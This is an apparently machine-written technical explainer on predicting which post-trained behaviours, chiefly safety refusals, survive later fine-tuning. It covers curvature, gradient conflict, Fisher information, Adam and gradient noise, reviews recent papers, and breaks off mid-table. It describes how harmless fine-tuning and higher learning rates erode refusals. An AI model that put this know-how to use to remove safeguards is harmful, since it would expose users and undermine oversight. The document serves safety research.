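# Predicting which post-trained behaviours survive further training from optimizer implicit bias

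## What is being predicted, and the terms needed

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. They then use much shorter rounds of training, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems step by step and refuses to help with serious harm. Often somebody later trains the model again, for example on medical questions or a company's support tickets. A behaviour from post-training sometimes disappears during this further training, even though the new material has nothing to do with it. Researchers would like to predict when this will happen, and the theory of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, may help.

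The best-known case is refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. At the step size and batch size that Meta recommends, this raised the share of 330 test requests that got a fully harmful answer from 0.3% to 16.1%. Bigger steps and smaller batches on the same data generally weakened refusal further. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained the same model on Dolly, a similar dataset, and reduced the rate of harmful answers, by their own measure, from about 16% to under 5% by changing only such settings. The data in both studies were harmless, but how much refusal survived depended heavily on the training settings.

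### Weights, losses and optimizers

A model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training uses a score for how badly the model is doing, called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of post-training, each example pairs a prompt with a target response. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target response, averaged over the examples, so it falls as the target responses become more probable.

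The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. At each step, gradient descent subtracts from every weight its slope times the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Computing the slopes over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate them from a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and smaller batches give noisier estimates of the slopes.

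Language models are usually trained with Adam, mostly in a variant, AdamW, that also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the slope and the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady slopes therefore moves about as far as one with large slopes. This matters for forecasting because much of the theory concerns plain gradient descent or SGD, while the models of interest are trained with Adam.

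Two other forms of post-training are preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and the loss falls as the model comes to favour the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be used with any of these losses. It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to those weights.

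### Two stages and two losses

The installing stage is the training that puts a behaviour into the model. A later run is any training after that stage that is not aimed at the behaviour. In the Llama-2 experiment, Meta's safety training was the installing stage and the pass over the Alpaca dataset was the later run.

In real training pipelines, it can be hard to tell whether a stage counts as a later run. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers published each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore installed nearly all of the safe behaviour.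 Whether the DPO stage counts as a later run depends on how much its data concerned refusals, which can't be determined from a released checkpoint. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by starting from one aligned model and training it on data that contains neither harmful content nor refusals.

Each stage has its own loss. The later-run loss is what the later run minimizes, for example the loss on Alpaca answers. The behaviour loss is the loss on examples of the behaviour, such as refusals to harmful requests, and it rises as the behaviour fades. During the later run the optimizer computes slopes of the later-run loss only, so the behaviour loss changes only as a side effect. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same arrangement for general abilities. They fine-tune a model, then measure the old pretraining loss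 at the new weights. A large rise in the loss on an earlier task after training on a new one has long been called catastrophic forgetting.

Survival means how much of the behaviour remains in the model's outputs. For refusals, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the model's response unsafe. The term comes from security research, but it is used even when the later training is harmless. Judges use different criteria. Kim and colleagues mostly counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of refusal keywords, whereas Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only responses that GPT-4 gave the worst score on a five-point scale. Their two figures of 16% therefore measure different things, and comparisons are safest within one study.

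Behaviour loss can also rise while the behaviour survives. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, but the model stops refusing only when some other opening becomes more probable than the refusal. A later run can remove most of the model's margin in favour of refusing before any answer changes, and then many answers may change within a few steps.

### Curvature, in a model with two weights

Slopes describe how a very small move in the weights changes a loss. For larger moves, one also needs curvature, which is how fast the slopes change. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might end the installing stage with both at zero and have the behaviour loss ½(100a² + b²). Moving a by 0.1 would then raise the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount would raise it by 0.005.

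The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of a loss, with a row and a column for each weight. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Sharpness is its largest eigenvalue, here 100, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Directional curvature is the curvature along a chosen direction. It is 100 along a, 1 along b, and 50.5 along the line halfway between them.

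A later run then uses the loss ½((a − 1)² + 100(b − 1)²). Its sharpness is also 100, but its steep direction is b. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 goes as follows.

| Steps | a | b | Later-run loss | Behaviour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.07 | 20.6 |

The first step does almost all of the learning and barely raises the behaviour loss. The other ninety-nine reduce the later-run loss by less than half a point but raise the behaviour loss by twenty, because the weight that has yet to converge, a, is the one the behaviour depends on. Someone who measured curvature only on the later-run loss would call a the flat direction and expect changes in it to do no harm. Comparing the sharpness of the two losses would not reveal the problem either, because it is the same for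 both.

The curvature of the later-run loss limits the learning rate and shapes the path of training. If the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, here 0.02, each step in b overshoots by more than the last. Training that hovers near this limit is at the edge of stability. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effects of the two curvatures. The curvature of the behaviour loss determines how much a move in a given direction raises that loss. The curvature of the later-run loss can bend a path that at first avoids the directions where the behaviour loss rises steeply, so that it later moves along them. A forecast that swaps the two curvatures gets both the path and the increase in behaviour loss wrong.

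Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in a large model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, they computed an update from a mix of mostly mathematical text, then measured how far the model could move along it before each of several losses began to rise. The curvature calculated from these distances was about ten times as high for general web text, which made up most of the model's training data, as for the other tasks.

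### What a forecast has to deliver

A developer can use a predicted ranking, even though attack success rates depend too much on the judge to be predicted exactly. One useful ranking compares later training runs, for example which of two ways to train a model on support tickets will remove more of its refusals. Another compares behaviours, to predict which one a given run will remove first.

Some behaviours can survive further training much better than others. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained models on only 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while a comparable run on a model tuned for science questions lowered its accuracy by only about 10%. Refusal can also weaken unevenly across topics. Qi and colleagues found that refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened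 more than refusals in other categories, across both models and all the harmless datasets they tried. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) studies how to predict changes on single examples. Given one mistake to be corrected by fine-tuning, it forecasts which examples the model now gets right will be wrong afterwards. The forecaster is a trained model and is not based on a theory of optimizers.

A ranking of later runs means little if one run learned less than the others. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate did much more damage to safety in most cases, but usually gave better task accuracy. The run with the lower learning rate may have kept its refusals because it learned less of the task. A matched-loss comparison addresses this by comparing runs when they have reached the same later-run loss.

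Differences persist under that test. When Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters to equal training loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more of the models' general abilities. This is an example of implicit bias, also known as implicit regularization. Many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and the optimizer tends to reach some of them rather than others, depending on its update rule and settings. Without this tendency, a forecast based on the optimizer would depend only on how much the model had learned.

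A behaviour with a low survival figure may be suppressed, meaning that it comes back after a few training steps or a change of prompt, or erased, meaning that it has to be learned again. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text in which some of its rules no longer occurred. They soon stopped using those rules, but the internal features behind them changed only after much longer training. A forecast should therefore specify whether it predicts suppression or erasure.

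### What the optimizer can explain, and what depends on the data

A prediction based on the optimizer can use three things: how far the later run moves the weights, in which direction, and how sensitive the behaviour is to movement in that direction. Distance is the easiest to control, through the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights are trained. Sensitivity is a property of the model before the later run starts, so pretraining and the stage that installed the behaviour largely determine it.

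The direction of the move is hard to know in advance. Watts and colleagues point out that whoever trains the base model usually does not know what others will later fine-tune it on, and may not know the direction even when they know the task. Researchers also disagree about which directions are dangerous. According to Springer and colleagues, the behaviour is sensitive to moves in a small number of directions and barely affected by moves in the rest. *AsFT*, a workshop paper on safer fine-tuning, reports something closer to the reverse. Moves along the line joining the unaligned model to the aligned one left safety intact, while moves at right angles to it were associated with rapid damage. On either view, distance alone is not enough to predict the ranking.

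Which behaviours survive also depends on the data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on three sets of harmless instructions and got attack success rates of 15.96% with Dolly, 18.46% with Alpaca and almost zero with ORCA, which also gave a more useful model than Dolly did. ORCA was more like safety data than the other two, but the similarity was so slight that they doubted it could be the whole explanation. The choice of examples within a dataset can matter much less. Guo and colleagues picked 100 examples either at random or for having gradients that conflicted most or least with safety, and refusals collapsed to a comparable degree each time.

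Whether a behaviour survives also depends on the data used to install it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared stock refusals, which repeat the same short apology, with refusals written for each request. Models learned the stock apology within about 100 steps, as quickly as they learned an arbitrary fixed sentence. After further harmless fine-tuning, models trained on request-specific refusals gave fewer harmful answers than those trained on stock refusals.

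The effects of the optimizer and the data can't be cleanly separated, because data affects the weights only through the gradients, which help set the direction in which the weights move. But a theory of optimizers takes the gradients as given, so it is most reliable when comparing two runs on the same data from the same starting model. Comparing Dolly with ORCA requires measuring what each dataset does to the weights, which can't be predicted from the learning rate or batch size.

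## Estimating the damage from distance moved and curvature

A forecast can start from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slopes and curvature at that point. Write B for the behaviour loss, θ for the weights at the end of the installing stage, and Δ for the total change that the later run makes to them. Then

B(θ + Δ) − B(θ) ≈ ∇B·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where ∇B is the gradient of the behaviour loss at θ and H is its Hessian there. The first term multiplies each weight's change by its slope and adds up the results. In the second, dividing ΔᵀHΔ by the squared length of Δ gives the directional curvature along Δ, so the formula becomes

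rise in behaviour loss ≈ gradient term + ½ × (distance moved)² × (directional curvature).

If the installing stage ended at a minimum of the behaviour loss, the gradient term is zero. A later run that moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 40 then raises the behaviour loss by ½ × 0.01 × 40 = 0.2. The increase would be 0.8 if the distance doubled, but only 0.4 if the curvature doubled. Watts and colleagues use the same formula for the pretraining loss, arguing that long pretraining leaves only a small gradient, though in their tests the formula usually overstated the damage.

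The two-weight example shows why distance alone can be a poor estimate of the damage. After one step, the weights had moved 1.00 in a direction with curvature 1.01. After a hundred steps, they had moved 1.18 in a direction with curvature 29. The distance grew by less than a fifth while the behaviour loss grew fortyfold, because the path had turned towards the sensitive weight.

### Gradient conflict

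One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L, where L is the later-run loss. The gradient term is therefore −η(∇B·∇L). It is positive when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, and a step that lowers one loss then raises the other. Researchers call this gradient conflict and usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

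The gradient term grows in proportion to distance and the curvature term with its square, so the gradient term dominates over short distances. Suppose the behaviour loss has a slope of 2 along the direction of movement and a curvature of 40. At a distance of 0.01, the gradient term is 0.02 and the curvature term is 0.002. At 0.1 both are 0.2, and beyond that the curvature term is larger. If the slope is −2 instead, the behaviour loss falls at first, returns to its starting value at a distance of 0.1, and is 0.4 above it at 0.2. A short test run could therefore suggest that some data strengthen a behaviour that a longer run on the same data would weaken.

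Conflict is easiest to find when the new data oppose the behaviour. In an experiment in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and the cosine between the fine-tuning gradient and the safety gradient stayed negative throughout. When the researchers removed the conflicting part of the gradient at each step, the model's safety stayed steady. The damage from harmless data is harder to explain this way, since Guo and colleagues found that even the harmless examples with the least conflict broke refusals.

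### Fisher information as a measure of curvature

A Hessian for billions of weights is too large to compute, so many researchers use the Fisher information matrix instead. To estimate it, they sample the model's own responses to prompts that call for the behaviour and compute the gradient of each response's log-probability. The Fisher curvature in a direction is the average squared slope of the log-probability in that direction. It is high when a small move that way greatly changes the probability of the model's current responses. The calculation needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes.

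Springer and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix is an exact substitute for the Hessian of the behaviour loss if the model, before the later run, gives every response to the behaviour's prompts with exactly the ideal probability. The rise in behaviour loss then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's response distributions before and after the run. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative and is zero at the start of the run, so its slope is zero at that point. Its Hessian at that point is the Fisher matrix.

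Many studies use the empirical Fisher, which replaces the sampled responses with target responses from a dataset. Guo and colleagues estimated it for each weight matrix, with refusals as the targets. In their baseline model, before safety training, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. The curvature of the safety loss was therefore concentrated in fewer directions.

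Fisher curvature can underestimate the damage to refusals because it becomes small when a model is very confident. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the curvature of its loss with respect to the log-odds of refusing is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Curvature measured on the confident model would therefore be about 25 times smaller than the curvature once its refusals have weakened to p = 0.5. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who found that safety training lowered the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold across most of the network, yet 100 harmless examples were enough to break the refusals.

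### When the two tasks do not conflict at first

Springer and colleagues begin by pointing out that brief training on harmless data breaks refusals, even though a simple calculation suggests that unrelated training should be harmless. If a behaviour is sensitive to only d directions out of n, a random move has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. For ten sensitive directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 700 million. But training updates are not random, and a path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend into them.

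They set out three requirements for this, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher curvature is at least λ in each of d directions, and the curvatures in all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The part of the later-run gradient that lies in the sensitive directions has length at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the later-run gradient turns, which accelerates the path into the sensitive directions. The acceleration is the Hessian of the later-run loss multiplied by its gradient. Its part in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, must have length at least γ.

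A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to illustrate what follows. Let the behaviour loss be ½λa², so only a affects the behaviour, and let the later-run loss near the starting point a = b = 0 be −gb − cab. The cross-curvature c determines how much the slope in a changes when b moves. Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

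At the start the later-run loss slopes only in b, so b moves at speed g and reaches about gt. That movement creates a slope of −cb in a, so a begins to move at speed cgt and reaches about cgt²/2. Putting this into the behaviour loss gives

½λ(cgt²/2)² = λc²g²t⁴/8.

This is the quartic law, which arises because the drift into the sensitive direction grows with the square of time and the damage grows with the square of the drift. The table gives the result for λ = 100 and c = g = 1. Its last column gives, for comparison, the damage from a small direct overlap alone, in which a moves at a constant speed of 0.1 from the start.

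| Time t | Drift in a from cross-curvature | Damage from cross-curvature | Damage from direct overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Damage from cross-curvature grows with the fourth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies it by sixteen. A behaviour could therefore seem safe for much of a run and then deteriorate quickly. But if the later run's initial direction overlaps the sensitive directions by only a tenth, that overlap does more damage than cross-curvature until t = 0.2. Total damage would grow with the fourth power of time from the start only if the later run began almost exactly at right angles to the sensitive directions.

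The example also shows how curvature and gradient conflict are related. At the start the behaviour loss has no slope, so the later run's gradient can't conflict with it. Once a and b are both positive, lowering the later-run loss means increasing a, which raises the behaviour loss, so the two gradients conflict. Springer and colleagues call the effect invisible to all existing defences, but note that a projection could keep working if it were continuously updated. In this example, removing the conflicting part of the gradient at every step, as in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, would stop nearly all of the drift. In June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues restated the argument as a more general framework, again starting from the claim that updates at right angles to the sensitive directions only seem safe.

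### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets. Three datasets were benign, three looked benign but were built to cause misalignment, and one was openly harmful. The researchers either trained all the weights for one pass or used LoRA for three passes. A judge model then scored the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

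| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
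| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. That is true of Qwen, but LLaMA trained with LoRA on summaries or maths problems scored 1.10, marginally below its starting score of 1.11. The same maths problems nearly tripled Qwen's score, so the effect of harmless data depended heavily on the model and on which weights were trained.

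To connect these scores with curvature, the researchers used 100 safe responses to estimate a Fisher matrix for each module of the network. They first compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions by random projection. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every module, as low-rank sensitivity requires. They then computed an Overlap Score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in a module's weights and F is its Fisher matrix. Without the compression, this score would be twice the curvature term in the basic estimate.

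When all the weights were trained, the score was about as high for the financial and medical advice as for the openly harmful data, and much lower for the benign datasets. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca instructions from the benign data, even though training on those instructions raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix computed on the original model less reliable.

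These results support the quadratic estimate for runs that train all the weights. They don't test the quartic law, because the experiments measured neither the curvature coupling nor the growth of damage over time. The score requires the weights from a finished run, so it can help decide whether to release a model but can't predict the damage from a run that hasn't started. It also combines distance with directional curvature, so a dataset may score highly just because it moved the weights further.

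### Where the quartic law can fail

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but the condition includes the coupling that produces the loss. If c is zero in the two-weight example, the behaviour survives. Only experiments can show how often real tasks have strong coupling. The researchers propose estimating γ before training, but think the second-order calculation currently takes too much computation. It may take less than they suggest, at least for small models, because multiplying a Hessian by a single vector takes only about as much computation as a few gradient evaluations and doesn't require computing the whole matrix.

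The mathematics also has gaps. The main result is that damage grows at least as fast as λγ²t⁴, but this counts the Fisher curvature λ twice, because γ already includes it. In the two-weight example, γ is √λ × cg = 10, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the right damage, and multiplying by λ again would make it a hundred times too large. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. It also subtracts an error term that grows as t³, which exceeds t⁴ at small t, so the bound may guarantee nothing in the early period it is meant to cover. The example avoids this problem because its behaviour loss is exactly quadratic. Another appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training. The correction for this grows as t², as fast as the drift, so the t⁴ law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

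Springer and colleagues also idealize the starting model. Even the weaker version of their optimality assumption requires the gradient of the behaviour loss to be zero at the starting weights. Real chat models still answer some harmful requests, and further safety training would usually reduce the number. Their behaviour loss therefore has a nonzero gradient, and early in a later run the first-order term can easily be larger than a quartic one.

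Gradient flow also has no step size, which is a more practical problem for a forecaster. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and a thousand steps at 0.001 both correspond to t = 1, so the law predicts the same damage for both. It doesn't explain why high learning rates would do more harm in runs of equal training time, or why they did so in runs that Rofin and colleagues matched for training loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound that includes the step size. Under some smoothness conditions, the forgetting in one step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current batch's loss. This is a reason to take smaller steps on batches with high loss. But adding the bound over a whole run gives about the same total for the two schedules above if the loss follows the same course in both, so the bound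 doesn't fully explain the extra harm from high learning rates either.

Adam can also undo the initial orthogonality. Suppose the later-run loss has a slope of 0.001 in the sensitive weight a and 1 in b. Gradient descent moves a only a thousandth as far as b, but Adam's rescaling moves both weights equally far while the slopes remain steady. With λ = 100, the damage when b has moved 0.1 is 0.0000005 under gradient descent and 0.5 under Adam. Adam can therefore move a sensitive weight far enough to cause damage even when its gradient is tiny and curvature contributes nothing to the movement.

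### Measuring the two terms during training

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) measured the terms of the expansion directly, at each step of a run, for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining data, and called the share of narrow data the concentration. They then trained it on pretraining data alone, which tends to reverse the effect of the fine-tuning. In the terms used here, the narrow fine-tuning is the installing stage, the training on pretraining data alone is the later run, and the fine-tuning loss is the behaviour loss.

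At each step of the later run, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into first-order and second-order terms. As the concentration rose, the second-order term became more important, and the curvature along the later run's updates rose steadily. This helps explain why the effects of fine-tuning last longer when pretraining data is mixed in, and the researchers conclude that curvature can erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients do not conflict. However, the model is very small, and a return to pretraining data is a special kind of later run because the model has already learned that text.

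In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) report results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained three small models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and then to sort news articles by topic. They calculated how the loss on the old task changed along individual Adam updates. In a uniform sample from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, 19 updates raised the old loss by more than 0.05 and passed the numerical checks. The first-order term accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them, and curvature added substantially in the other two. All the large increases they checked in Qwen were mainly first-order.

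The two studies start their expansions at different points, which helps reconcile them. Suppose the weights leave a minimum of the behaviour loss in a straight line, in N equal steps of length s, along a direction with curvature κ. An expansion around the starting point attributes the entire rise, ½κN²s², to curvature. If each step is expanded separately, the second-order terms add up to only ½κNs², a fraction 1/N of the total. The rest appears as first-order, because after the first step the weights are no longer at the minimum and the behaviour loss has a slope. In a run of 100 such steps, expanding each step separately would make 99% of the damage first-order, although there would be no damage without curvature. The measurements of Ruscio and colleagues are therefore compatible with a large role for curvature over a whole run. The simple model also predicts that second-order terms matter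 most early on, and both updates that curvature amplified were the ninth of 128.

Ruscio and colleagues also separated each Adam update into a part from the current batch and a part from the stored average of earlier gradients. The models got worse at the old task mainly because they gave less total probability to its set of answers. This happened in all 18 runs, although in 16 of them the models became better at choosing between those answers. In each of the 13 runs they replayed step by step, the stored part lowered this total probability and the current part raised it. In one Qwen run, the stored part contributed +11.2 to the loss and the current part −2.7, and the total rise was 10.5. The harmful contributions came mostly from gradients of the new task that were at least five steps old. Someone who checked only for conflict with the current gradient would have predicted that the old answers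 would become more probable.

Clearing the stored average partway through training reduced the final loss on the old task in all six Adam runs, though much of this benefit may have come from slower learning. When the Pythia runs were compared at equal loss on the new task, clearing the average raised the old-task loss by 0.004 at one target and lowered it by 0.026 at another.

### How far a local estimate reaches

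Even a very accurate local model may not predict what is lost over a full run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to predict a fact's margin, which is the log-probability of its correct answer minus that of the strongest rival. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero. They nudged the weights in a few chosen directions, repeated the training that followed, and recorded how each margin changed. The local model they built from these probes predicted the effects of new small nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the same local model failed.

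The main reason is how far the weights move. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting one fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest change for which the local model had been checked. More precise measurements at the starting point would not help. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can agree in value and in any chosen number of derivatives throughout a region around the start, but have very different probabilities of forgetting once training leaves that region.

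They had more success with the smaller goal of identifying facts that are unlikely to be forgotten. Before the test runs, they calculated how far each fact's margin was from a boundary just above zero, and how much the fact's sensitivity to the updates might change during training. A bound that accounted for this change held in all 112 conditions they tested, but it can certify only facts whose sensitivity changes by less than the distance to the boundary. A simpler bound that treated the sensitivity as fixed failed in 14 conditions, and every fact on which it failed had a change in sensitivity larger than that distance. One could in principle make the same comparison for refusals, using the margin between refusing and complying instead of the margin between answers.

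The compute needed for the probes grows with the square of the number of training steps, and Su and Zhang's runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps. They also used plain SGD with LoRA for the later run. Under Adam, the effect of a nudge was no longer proportional to its size after about ten steps.

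## What learning rate, batch size and gradient noise do to training

A local estimate of how much further training damages a behaviour takes the weight change and the curvature of the behaviour loss as given, but the learning rate and batch size affect both. They help determine how far and in what direction the weights move during further training, and the values used earlier, when the behaviour was trained in, help determine how sharply curved the behaviour loss is when further training begins.

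### Gradient noise

Suppose the slope of the loss in one weight varies from example to example with variance s². Averaging over a random batch of B examples reduces this to s²/B. SGD multiplies the result by the learning rate η, so each step adds a random displacement with variance η²s²/B. Over k steps, if the noise is independent from step to step, the variance grows to kη²s²/B. To compare runs that have made the same progress along the average slope, hold the training time t = kη fixed. The variance is then

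t × (η/B) × s².

The factor η/B is the noise scale. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) gives it as ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples, because the paper sums the loss over the dataset instead of averaging it. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, divides the noise scale by one minus the momentum coefficient. The usual coefficient of 0.9 therefore makes the noise scale ten times as large.

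Near a minimum, the slope pulls the weights back while gradient noise pushes them away, so SGD at a constant learning rate never settles. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats its long-run behaviour as a stable probability distribution centred on the minimum. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of that distribution is about ηs²/(2Bh), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and s² is the variance of per-example gradients in that direction. For equal noise, the weights therefore move further from the minimum in flatter directions.

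Smith and Le argue that noise also steers training towards wide minima. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and training went on long enough, a run would spend ten times as long in a one-dimensional valley with curvature 1 as in an equally deep one with curvature 100. In their experiments on a small network and 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the batch size that gave the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate, as expected if the two affect accuracy through the noise scale. Post-training runs are usually too short to reach these long-run proportions, so for them the argument supports only a tendency towards wide minima.

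Gradient noise in the later run is predicted to cause direct damage of ½κ × kη²s²/B through a given weight, where κ is the curvature of the behaviour loss in that weight, k is the number of steps, η is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the per-example gradient and B is the batch size. This assumes that the later-run loss is too flat in that weight to pull it back. The damage is limited for weights that the later-run examples hardly use, because s is small for them. In a run of one pass over the data, halving the batch size also doubles the number of steps. At a fixed learning rate, this quadruples the random variance, but it also doubles the steady movement along the average slope. Qi and colleagues generally saw weaker refusals with smaller batches, but this isn't clear evidence about noise, because the extra steady movement could also explain it.

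Adam scales differently from plain SGD because it divides each slope by its recent typical size. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) work through a simple case for RMSprop, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the slopes. When noise dominates, the typical size of a slope is about s/√B, where s is the noise in a single example's slope and B is the batch size. If the true slope is g and the learning rate is η, the weight drifts by kηg√B/s over k steps, with a random variance of kη² whatever the batch size. Keeping both quantities the same with a batch four times as large requires doubling the learning rate and taking a quarter as many steps. This is the square-root rule, whereas plain SGD needs four times the learning rate. The same rule changes Adam's β₁ and β₂, which set how much of each running average it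 keeps at every step, from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.999 to 0.996.

Malladi and colleagues tested the square-root rule on language models and found that small-batch and large-batch runs ended within 0.5 of each other in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) raises two objections that matter for short fine-tuning runs: a rule can preserve the equation for RMSprop while changing the starting values of its running averages, and the rule seems valid only near convergence.

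The simple case suggests that random movement of the weights does little damage by itself. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight moved only by noise drifts about 0.0006 in 1,000 steps, while a weight pushed in the same direction at every step moves 0.02. If the noise is independent across weights, it raises the behaviour loss by ½kη² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, where k is the number of steps and η is the learning rate. For these 1,000 steps, that sum would have to reach five million to raise the loss by 1. If noise affects survival, it probably does so by changing which solution training approaches.

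### The penalty from finite steps

Even without noise, gradient descent favours some solutions over others, because it follows the slope measured at the start of a step until the step ends. Gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, would keep adjusting to the slope along the way. To second order, over a time η it would change the weights by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where L is the loss being trained and H is, here, the Hessian of that loss. Gradient descent makes only the first of these changes, so it departs from the flow by −½η²H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the gradient, an extra term in the loss would cause the same departure. Gradient descent therefore approximately follows the gradient flow of

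L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this penalty on steep places and confirmed in small image classifiers that higher learning rates led to flatter solutions. They illustrated it with a model whose output is the product of two weights, a and b. If the target output is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. The sharpness at such a pair is a² + b².

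The table shows where gradient descent ends if we treat a run starting from a = 3 and b = 0 as the later run. The behaviour needs a to stay at 3, and its loss is 50(a − 3)².

| Learning rate | Final a | Final b | Sharpness of later-run loss | Distance moved | Behaviour loss |
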